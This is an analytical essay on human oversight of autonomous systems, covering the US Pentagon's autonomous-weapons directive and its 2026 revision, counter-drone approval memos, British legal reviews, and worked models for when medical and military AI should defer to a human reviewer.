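Every weapon the directive covers, including those exempt from senior review, must leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment" over how they use force. That doesn't mean that a person must approve each strike, though people often read it that way. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't appear in the policy, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

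The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that the required judgment is about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and that manual control isn't necessary. It quotes a 2018 government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to destroy missile launchers in a stretch of desert. She checks recent images for civilians, sets the boundary of the search area, limits the mission to 40 minutes and launches. The drones then find and attack launchers without asking anyone for approval. If she had good grounds for her choices, the mission could well satisfy the directive, but much depends on how long her information stays accurate. Forty minutes may be fine in empty desert but far too long beside a road full of refugees.

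The flexible wording lets one policy cover both a missile-defence gun, whose crew has only seconds to react, and a drone that can search for an hour. It also gives officials little basis for refusing a weapon for lack of human judgment, since almost any design leaves some judgment to a person. No such arrangement satisfies opponents who think it wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new directive kept many of the old one's shortcomings. It also noted that the update dropped "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but this changes little because the text defines an operator as a person.

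The Pentagon's public statements promise more human control than its policy requires. In June 2026 an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). Even if that is accurate, the department could change the practice without amending the directive. The targeting doctrine it approved in April already anticipates that the military may have to adopt completely autonomous systems.

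### New reviews and waivers

A weapon that has passed both reviews needs two new ones if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. Only the first of these concerns software, which is sensible. A drone approved for the open sea would probably need new reviews before it could hunt boats in a crowded harbour, even if its code hadn't changed. Smaller changes still require testing to check that they haven't damaged a critical safety feature.

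The directive doesn't define "substantial", so the way officials word the original approval matters a lot. An approval for "maritime targets" could cover the harbour, but one for "warships more than 20 kilometres from shore" would not.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. Even with a waiver, the weapon must still be tested and its legality reviewed. The defence act for 2026 also requires that Congress be notified of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. An automatic expiry after, say, six months would let the department respond to an emergency without the waiver becoming the weapon's permanent approval.

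### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum ordering the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it yearly after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September. Officials were still working on the revision after UN talks in Geneva that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Washington Post. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 rules seem to remain in force and any account of the changes is a guess.

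The Geneva talks give some indication of what the US government wants. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on the last day pressing for changes to a draft international agreement. The negotiators removed a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before an attack, and another that autonomous weapons work predictably and safely.

A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to the short deadline and to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to the deaths of American troops, allied soldiers and civilians. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including from AI that only recommends targets. He also asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense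 Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

His most interesting concern is that an adversary could sabotage a hastily fielded weapon so that it kills civilians in a host country, which might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. This is a purely military reason for careful testing, so it should also persuade officials who give little weight to humanitarian arguments.

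Some arguments for revising the directive concern what it covers rather than speed. CSIS wants the definition to include all the software used from finding a target to striking it. An officer who approves 80 software-generated targets an hour has 45 seconds for each, yet the directive may classify the missile as semi-autonomous and leave out the software. An article from INSS, the National Defense University's research institute, similarly calls the directive necessary but insufficient for current AI.

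The argument for faster fielding is that enemies adapt their drones and jammers quickly, so a weapon that waits two years for approval may be obsolete when it arrives. The leaders of the Pentagon's drone reform, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want the department to use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test and exposes weaknesses that a test range will miss. But units tend to know much more about their intended targets than about the people they hit by mistake. Combat results are therefore better evidence of effectiveness than of safety, and people may die before anyone has that evidence.

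### Counter-drone weapons and the cost of delay

Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of weapons that bring down drones over American bases and other sites. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the new rules. Officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the department's counter-drone work. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office.

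A service may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials are to grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and the corrected copy omits a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel.

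The memorandum doesn't change the senior review, but it still matters for autonomous weapons. A supervised gun defending a base, or a jammer that disables drones by itself, usually qualifies for an exemption from that review, so the main checks left are the safety and legal reviews that Hegseth wants to speed up. According to the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the policy doesn't authorise breaking the law or compromising public safety.

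Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, because a base without defences can also lose people. Suppose a base expects one damaging drone attack a year and a new gun would stop half of them. A 60-day delay would then allow an average of 0.5 × 60/365, or about 0.08, more attacks. Suppose also that the gun has a 10% chance of having a fault that the extra 60 days of testing would find, and that an undetected fault would have a 20% chance of bringing down a friendly aircraft over the following year. Skipping the tests would then lose an average of 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.02, aircraft. Fielding the gun at once is better only if losing an aircraft is less than about four times as bad as a drone attack, which is clearly not the case if the attack would damage a hangar and the aircraft is a crewed helicopter.

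The department's rules encourage officials to do only half of this calculation. An official who refuses must sign a rationale that goes to a task force working for faster deployment, while the published descriptions mention no similar duty for an approval. An official with mild doubts will therefore find it easier to approve. Requiring a short written reason for every decision would correct this imbalance with little extra work.

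### A command that buys and tests its own weapons

Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October 2027.

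According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command and notify Congress within 60 days, but its commander needs Senate confirmation, and the special buying powers Hegseth described may need legislation. West and Strasiser, who run the project, wrote that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

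Under the 2023 text, the new command's autonomous weapons would need the same senior review as any others. Testing is the bigger concern. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would create a similar command with its own budget line and "operational test authority", putting buyers, users and testers under one commander. This would save time, since the testers would know what the troops need. But the commander's success would depend on how many drones reach the field, and he would presumably influence the careers of the testers who could report that a drone isn't ready.

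### The public record of reviews and testing

As of 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the senior review. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. In June the Pentagon said that its AI doesn't "autonomously select or strike targets", which suggests that few or no AI weapons subject to the review are in use, though some could be in development.

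Several explanations fit this silence. Services may avoid the review by designing weapons that qualify for an exemption, which would mean the directive affects weapon design. They may label capable weapons semi-autonomous. Or officials may have approved weapons and classified the decisions. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so they don't know whether the procedure is strict, lenient or mostly unused.

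Congress should be better informed because the 2025 defence act requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and the department must explain any change to the directive within 30 days. Publishing the yearly number of reviews, refusals and waivers would also let the public see whether the procedure has any effect, and the totals seem unlikely to help an enemy.

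There is better evidence about testing capacity, and it is discouraging. The directive requires realistic tests of every covered weapon, however the service buys it. But the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office is independent of the services, approves test plans only for major programmes and others on its oversight list. In February 2026 that list reportedly included 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes. Not all of the rest involve autonomy, but for those that do, the services mostly judge their own tests. In May 2025 Hegseth had also ordered the director's office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The department's responsible AI division was also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled, according to a congressional audit described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

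Staff matter because finding rare errors takes a lot of testing. If a weapon completes 300 independent, realistic test attacks without hitting anything it shouldn't, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05). A force that used 2,000 of these weapons could still hit as many as 20 wrong targets. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean tests, and a significant software update could invalidate some of them. Simulation can supply many of the extra runs, but someone has to check that the simulated enemy behaves like a real one.

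### Legal reviews in the United States and Britain

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at military targets. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon rules require a legal review of every weapon it acquires. Weapons exempt from the senior review still need a legal review, so the legal review covers far more weapons.

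Autonomy makes the question about directing the weapon harder to answer. Software that tells tanks from buses in a desert may fail in a snowy town, whereas a rifle's legality hardly depends on where a soldier carries it. The lawyers therefore need test results for each environment. They also have to decide what error rate would make an attack indiscriminate, because the treaty doesn't specify one. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a jammer that resembles ten earlier ones but is very little for a new target-recognition system, although the lawyers can delay the start of that period by asking for better data.

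Britain has ratified the protocol, and military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre in Shrivenham carry out its Article 36 reviews. The ministry doesn't publish them. Its internal AI policy, JSP 936, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to an article in The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army. A related British document refers to "meaningful human control", a phrase that 42 states endorsed in a joint statement in September 2025.

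| | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard for human involvement | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Appropriate human oversight |
| Source of the duty to review legality | The department's own rules | Article 36 |
| Special approval for autonomous weapons | Three senior officials, twice | No equivalent public rule; responsible officers in each part of the ministry oversee AI |
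| Policy on fully autonomous weapons | Allowed after review | Britain says it has none and doesn't intend to develop any |
| Publication of individual reviews | No | No |

Britain has a firmer legal duty to review new weapons than the United States, which has a clearer list of who must approve what. Both countries reveal about equally little to outsiders. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions leaves each state to judge its own weapons, and no international body checks its conclusions.

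### Outside members

Everyone on the Pentagon's working group must be a federal employee or an active-duty service member. This rule closely follows the wording of an exemption in the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law under which the FDA's expert committee meets in public. Adding one outside member could bring the group under that law. The law normally requires public notice and open meetings, but it allows closed sessions for classified matters.

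The reviewing officials also have other interests in the outcome. The under secretary for research and engineering helps set research priorities for autonomous weapons and then decides whether to develop specific weapons. The under secretary for acquisition runs the purchasing system that the review may delay. Either could favour approval while acting in good faith. Congress's new AI Futures Steering Committee, which is to write policy on advanced AI, won't offset these interests because it also consists of senior Pentagon officials, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

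Secrecy is a good reason to keep the file classified and to choose outside members with security clearance, because an enemy who learned which camouflage defeats a weapon's target recognition could use it on every truck. But secrecy, though it is the usual objection to outside members, doesn't justify excluding everyone who works outside the department. The department already shares much of the same information with contractors, who have a financial interest in the weapon.

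A better objection is command responsibility, the principle that commanders answer for the force their troops use, though it applies mostly to decisions in battle. A professor who votes against a weapon doesn't answer for the soldiers who die because they didn't have it, and a commander who answers for a bad attack needs real authority over it. But the senior review takes place months or years before the battle, and the three officials who conduct it won't command the unit that uses the weapon either.

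Outside experts have advised the Pentagon and Britain's Ministry of Defence on AI ethics, but the bodies they sit on do not approve individual weapons. The Defense Innovation Board, whose members came largely from universities and technology companies, proposed the AI ethics principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The British ministry's AI ethics panel, which includes outside experts, only advises, and a House of Lords committee recommended in 2023 that the ministry expand the panel's role.

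Developers can also impose limits through their contracts. But when Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". A company's terms of service are also a poor substitute for review because the military can buy from a competitor with looser terms.

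The working group would be better with two or three outsiders who have security clearances but no veto. One could be a specialist in civilian harm and another a human-factors researcher or a retired operator of a similar weapon. If they objected in writing, the three officials would have to reply in writing before approving the weapon, and both documents would go to Congress with the yearly report. The officials would remain responsible for the decision.

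## Deciding when a system must defer to a human

A panel that lets a weapon or a medical system act alone must also specify in writing when the system has to defer to a human. The deferral rule can contain three kinds of condition. A fixed exclusion bars the system from a whole class of decisions, regardless of its confidence. A confidence threshold requires it to defer when its estimated chance of being right is too low. An external trigger requires it to defer for reasons other than that estimate, such as missing data, unfamiliar conditions or a person's request.

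The table gives invented examples.

| Kind of rule | CT tool that sorts head scans | Armed drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed exclusion | Never clears a child's scan | Never attacks a person |
| Confidence threshold | Hands over any scan with an estimated probability of bleeding above 2% | Hands over any vehicle it identifies with less than 98% confidence |
| External trigger | The image is blurred, or a doctor asks for a human reading | Navigation fails, or the operator takes over |

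Exclusions and triggers are easier to audit than thresholds. An inspector can search the log for any child's scan that the tool cleared, whereas a threshold depends on the software's own confidence score. But exclusions also send many easy cases to people. Utah's prescribing pilot relies heavily on exclusions and triggers. It excludes controlled substances and sends a case to a doctor if a newer prescription has a different dose.

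### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the system has a chance p of being right about a case and the human who would take it over has a chance q. An error costs C, and a human review costs h, in whatever units the panel likes. If the system acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it defers, the expected cost is (1 − q)C + h. Deferring is cheaper when

(1 − q)C + h < (1 − p)C, which simplifies to p < q − h/C.

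The system should defer when the human is more likely to be right, by a margin large enough to justify the expense of a review. The margin is small when the harm from an error far outweighs the expense of the review.

If a human is right 95% of the time, with an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 2, the threshold is 0.95 − 2/100 = 0.93. Suppose the system handles 1,000 cases and has a 0.99 chance of being right on 800 of them, 0.92 on 150 and 0.70 on 50. The rule defers the 200 cases below the threshold. The table compares this with other policies, and with what happens if the human is right only 88% of the time.

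| Policy | Total cost if q = 0.95 | Total cost if q = 0.88 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system decides everything | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| A human decides everything | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| The system defers 200 cases | 2,200 | 3,600 |
| The system defers 50 cases | 2,350 | 2,700 |

With the better human, deferring 200 cases saves 1,300 compared with full automation, and 1,150 of that comes from the 50 hardest cases. The other 150 cases are close to the threshold, so it makes little difference whether the human or the system decides them.

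With the weaker human, the same software and threshold cost 3,600, more than having no human at all. The panel would have to recalculate the threshold. At the new value of 0.86, the system defers only the 50 hardest cases, and the total cost is 2,700. A hospital could make this mistake without noticing if it set its threshold using its best radiologists and then sent the cases to whoever was on duty at night.

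### Who receives the case

Research on machines that decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces one version of this trade-off to his 1970 work. In that version, rejecting a case carries a constant penalty c, and the system answers only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. The formula gives the same result if the human is always right and an error carries a penalty of 1.

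Chow's rule does not account for what happens to a case after it is rejected. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the call despite its uncertainty. If the doctor knows some other illness well, the model should pass the doctor more of those cases than its own uncertainty would suggest. Madras and colleagues call their approach "learning to defer" because the software uses past decisions to learn where the human tends to be right. They proved that Chow's kind of rule is a special case of this approach, in which the human's expected loss is the same for every decision.

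One study tested deferral with three simulated decision-makers: one accurate, one strongly biased and one inconsistent. Deferring could make the whole system more accurate and less biased, even when the decision-maker was flawed. The data were partly synthetic because real records of human decisions are hard to get and evaluate.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that when reviews are free and all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the system is no more likely than the expert to be right on that case. They also showed why it can be a mistake to build the model first and add the deferral rule afterwards. For example, a simple model might be unable to handle two groups of patients at once, while the expert is excellent on the larger group. If the model is trained alone on both groups, it does badly on each. If engineers train the model and the deferral rule together, the model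 can specialise in the smaller group and the rule can send the other cases to the expert.

A system that has specialised around one team's strengths works well with that team but may have serious gaps when another takes over, so a panel should probably treat a large change in staff as a material change, just like a software update.

### Limited human time

The formula treats the cost of a review as fixed, but that cost rises when reviewers are busy. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* shows how many cases a deferral rule can send to reviewers. The software in the study identified patients' other illnesses from their records. It had to send 49% to 54% of patients to a human, depending on the method, to raise its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) from 0.70 to 0.82 on the remaining patients.

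*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models deferred cases as a queue, so handing over one more case does more harm when others are already waiting. For example, a radiologist might read an average of ten scans an hour, with random variation in both arrivals and reading times. In the standard queueing model, if eight scans arrive per hour, each spends an average of 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes, waiting and being read. If a more cautious threshold for deferral raises arrivals to 9.5 an hour, the average becomes 1/(10 − 9.5) hours, or two hours. A change that seems to make the system modestly safer therefore quadruples the delay, including for patients who are bleeding.

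Other methods limit workload directly. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns during operation which people and models are good at which cases, while keeping each within a long-run workload limit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for changes in human accuracy as work accumulates, and sets a minimum and maximum human workload.

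Even a slight fall in the human's accuracy can change how many cases the system should defer. In the worked example, suppose that reviewing 200 cases instead of 50 lowers that accuracy from 95% to 94%. Deferring 200 cases then costs 800 + 200 × 8 = 2,400, slightly more than the 2,350 for deferring 50. The panel therefore needs to measure accuracy on the deferred cases and at the workload its rule will create. A radiologist's average over all scans includes many easy ones that the tool will no longer send her.

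### Measurements and value judgments

Engineers and statisticians can estimate some inputs to the formula. Others depend on what the panel thinks matters.

| Input | What the panel can measure | What it has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p, the system's accuracy | How often it is right at each level of confidence | How much evidence is enough |
| q, the human's accuracy | How often staff are right on deferred cases | Whose accuracy to use if staff differ |
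| C, the cost of an error | How many patients die or recover after each kind of error | How bad a missed bleed is compared with a false alarm |
| h, the cost of review | Minutes of work and length of the queue | Whose waiting counts, and how much |

A single error cost C is too simple for the CT tool. If it wrongly flags a healthy patient, a radiologist wastes a few minutes, but if it wrongly clears a scan, someone may die. If r is the estimated probability of bleeding and M is the cost of a missed bleed, clearing the scan has an expected cost of rM. Sending it to a radiologist who catches nearly every bleed costs about h, the cost of the review. The tool should therefore clear a scan only if r is below h/M. A threshold of 2% implies that a missed bleed is as bad as 50 extra reviews. A panel that thinks it is as bad as 1,000 should set the threshold at 0.1%. Members may dislike comparing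 missed bleeds with reviews, but any threshold they choose implies such a comparison.

Sometimes the cut-off for human review is chosen to meet a workload target, and the number of missed cases follows from that choice. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to fit AI into screening, describes a simulation in which researchers chose a cut-off in advance so that about half of the mammograms would need no human reading. That is a reasonable way to explore how much reading AI could save. But a hospital that did the same in practice would be indirectly setting the number of missed cancers it accepts, so the panel should ask what that number is.

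Deferring to a human also delays some people more than others. If the CT tool is less sure about patients with metal implants, they will wait longer under the same threshold, and so will anyone behind them in the queue. In a war, soldiers under fire may have to wait while the operator checks a target. Madras and colleagues point out that if doctors are biased against a group, deferring that group's cases more often can make its treatment less fair. The panel could set a different threshold for that group or, better, address the doctors' bias.

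### Errors the system is confident about

A threshold catches only low-confidence errors. In the worked example, the system should make about eight errors among the 800 cases where its chance of being right is 0.99, and no human sees them. That may be acceptable if the 0.99 is accurate, which depends on the system's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right.

Suppose 40 of the 800 scans come from a new scanner on which the tool is right only 60% of the time, though it still reports 99% confidence. These scans produce about 16 extra errors at a cost of roughly 1,560, which is more than the 1,300 saved by deferral. Raising the threshold to 0.98 wouldn't catch any of these scans, but a trigger that sends every scan from an unapproved scanner to a radiologist would.

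*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live cases differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating. Panels should generally ask for a silent run like this at their own site, because it can reveal such problems before anyone's treatment depends on the system.

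Panels can also misread a score as a probability. A very high risk rank is a good reason to look at a mammogram again, but it doesn't mean that cancer is likely. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* examined Norwegian mammograms that AI models ranked in the riskiest 5% but that stayed free of cancer through two later screening rounds. The full set had 129,385 examinations and 947 cancers, including those that appeared between screenings. The top 5% is about 6,470 examinations, so at least 85% of them had no cancer even if the ranking captured every case.

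Confident errors also tend to stay hidden. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a setting in which the software receives the right answer only for cases it hands to a human. Such a system gets no feedback on the cases it decides confidently, unless the panel also sends people a random sample of them.

### Two tests in breast screening

The best evidence on such a rule in clinical practice comes from the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those scoring 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

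*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

Finding more cancers at screening isn't quite enough, because some of them might never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval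 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the upper confidence limit is just below that.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 with AI compared with 93 without. The count is accurate, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't establish that AI lowers the rate of missed cancers. Other results were more clearly favourable. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

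A radiologist still looked at every mammogram in the MASAI trial. The trial is therefore good evidence that a score can be used to decide which cases need a second person, but it didn't test whether a system can safely clear cases with no person at all. The AI's marks may also have helped the radiologists, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the deferral rule.

In an earlier study, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested the bolder step on stored images. They built CoDoC, a small program added to an existing diagnostic AI. It uses the AI's confidence score for an image to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or send the image through the ordinary clinical process. They estimated from past cases how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, then set CoDoC to defer to the clinicians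 wherever they did better. They smoothed these estimates because the data used to fit the British version included only 243 cancers, so few that many thresholds look equally good, some only by luck.

CoDoC's developers tested it on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. They report that, compared with two readers and an arbitrator, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% and clinical work by 66%, with equivalent detection. (Their specificity figures, 96.1% for the readers and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a reduction in false positives closer to 20%.) For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved results with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly, so a panel can't assume that every product's score is good enough to set a threshold for deferral.

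Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, described the settings as "hypothetical". The radiologists' answers came from old records, made when they read every image, so the study doesn't show how they would perform on a day of only difficult images.

### Decisions reserved for people

The threshold formula accounts only for accuracy, the harm from errors and the cost of review. Many people think a human should make some decisions, above all the decision to kill someone, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

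A panel can't create a fixed exclusion by making C very large. As C grows, h/C shrinks towards zero and the rule becomes "defer when p is below q", so a machine that is more accurate than the human still acts alone. The formula yields a ban only if a human decision has value in itself, apart from its results.

The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that humans must stay in charge whenever a military uses force, and that no machine should decide who lives or dies, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Some other arguments depend more on facts. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law of war requires, Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports. The office also worries about accountability, and about armed groups and criminals getting weapons that target people.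 The person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where.

One objection to the ICRC's principle is that civilians would rather not be hit at all. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, soldiers would strike 30 civilian vehicles by mistake and a machine would strike 10. Requiring a human decision would then lead to the loss of 20 more vehicles and the people in them. Someone who accepts the principle has to argue either that it justifies these losses or that the losses are not real. The second argument is fairly convincing at present, because no public data support figures like these, and testing whether software can recognise a truck does little to show whether it can judge if destroying the truck justifies the risk to the family next to it.

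Another reply is that speed can make human approval impossible, as with a salvo of incoming missiles. This is a good objection to a ban on all autonomous weapons, but few opponents of these weapons ask for one. The ICRC and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any that are unpredictable or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. A gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal under these proposals.

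Defenders of autonomous weapons can also say that a human has already decided, because a commander chose to launch. The phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to define when that is enough. It has no agreed definition, but most versions require that a person understands the weapon and its surroundings, limits where and for how long it operates, and can intervene. The commander who sends 20 drones into the desert for 40 minutes may have meaningful control if a person only has to set the limits, but not if a person has to approve each target. An officer who approves a target every 45 seconds meets the stricter-sounding requirement but may have less real control than the commander. The American directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.

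A weapons panel can exclude attacks on people without settling the moral question, because errors against people are irreversible and nobody has yet measured them well. If that is its only reason, the panel should accept that better evidence could change its mind. A panel that shares the ICRC's principle should keep the exclusion even if the evidence improves.

### The 2026 UN talks

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Countries have argued for more than a decade about whether to add specific bans and limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible text after American and Russian pressure had weakened it, but they did not agree on whether it would be binding.

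The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. The expert group will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of the year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations, and about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could have blocked it.

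Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution of a General Assembly committee in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. With that much support, willing countries could probably agree on a treaty elsewhere, but the treaty wouldn't bind the military powers that stayed out. For the next two years or so, each defence ministry will mostly decide for itself which decisions its weapons must leave to people.

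### When nobody answers

Research on deferral usually assumes that a human eventually decides every case the software hands over. But the radiologist may be in surgery, or the radio link may be down. The panel therefore needs to decide what the system does by default if no one answers within a set time.

Doing nothing is often the wrong default, because "nothing" can have very different consequences. These would be plausible choices.

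| System | Default if nobody answers in time | What to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CT tool | Put the scan at the top of the urgent queue and page a second radiologist | Leaving it in the ordinary queue, which treats it as clear |
| Prescription renewal | Give a short supply at the same dose if stopping is riskier than continuing | Cutting off a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly |
| Automated insulin delivery | Return to the patient's preset background dose and sound an alarm | Stopping insulin altogether |
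| Armed drone searching for targets | Hold fire and return | Treating silence as permission |

A good default is usually the option that people can most easily reverse later, provided it doesn't cause serious harm while they wait. For many long-term medicines, a short-term supply meets this test, but a patient who has just reported signs of internal bleeding should be sent to emergency care instead. Holding fire meets the test for a drone that is looking for targets. The choice is harder for a missile-defence gun on a crewed ship, because holding fire may mean losing the ship. The ship's commander therefore has to decide before an attack which incoming objects the gun may engage without further approval.

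The default also affects the threshold. In the worked example, each deferred case costs 7 when the human responds. If only 90% of requests get a timely answer and each of the others costs 30 in delay and harm, the average cost of deferring rises to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 30 = 9.3, and the threshold drops from 0.93 to about 0.91. The system should then decide the 150 cases at 0.92 itself, since the expected error cost of each is 8, which is less than the cost of deferring.

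If the formula is applied literally, the system does more by itself when fewer people are available to supervise it. That may be right for a short gap in cover, but it is dangerous as a standing policy because a hospital could cut staff, let its response rate fall and then cite the formula as a reason to automate more. A panel can prevent this by setting a minimum response rate in the approved conditions of use. If fewer than, say, 95% of requests in a week get an answer in time, the tool reverts to sorting scans only when a radiologist is on duty to check them.

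## Whether the human can take over the decision

As the worked example showed, deferral can produce worse results than full automation if the human isn't accurate enough on the cases the system hands over. That accuracy depends on the situation as well as the person. The same radiologist may do well mid-morning with the patient's notes open, and badly at 4 a.m. with 12 scans waiting and the tool's wrong answer on her screen.

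| What the person needs | How it can fail with the CT tool | How it can fail with an armed drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | The tool pages her when the patient is already deteriorating | The drone asks for a decision four seconds before it passes the target |
| Information | She gets the scan but not the note about last year's brain surgery | The operator sees the label "launcher" but not the video behind it |
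| Skill | She has read few scans by herself since the tool arrived | The operator has practised only with correct identifications |
| Authority | She needs a senior colleague's signature to overrule the tool | Only a headquarters that is out of contact can cancel the attack |
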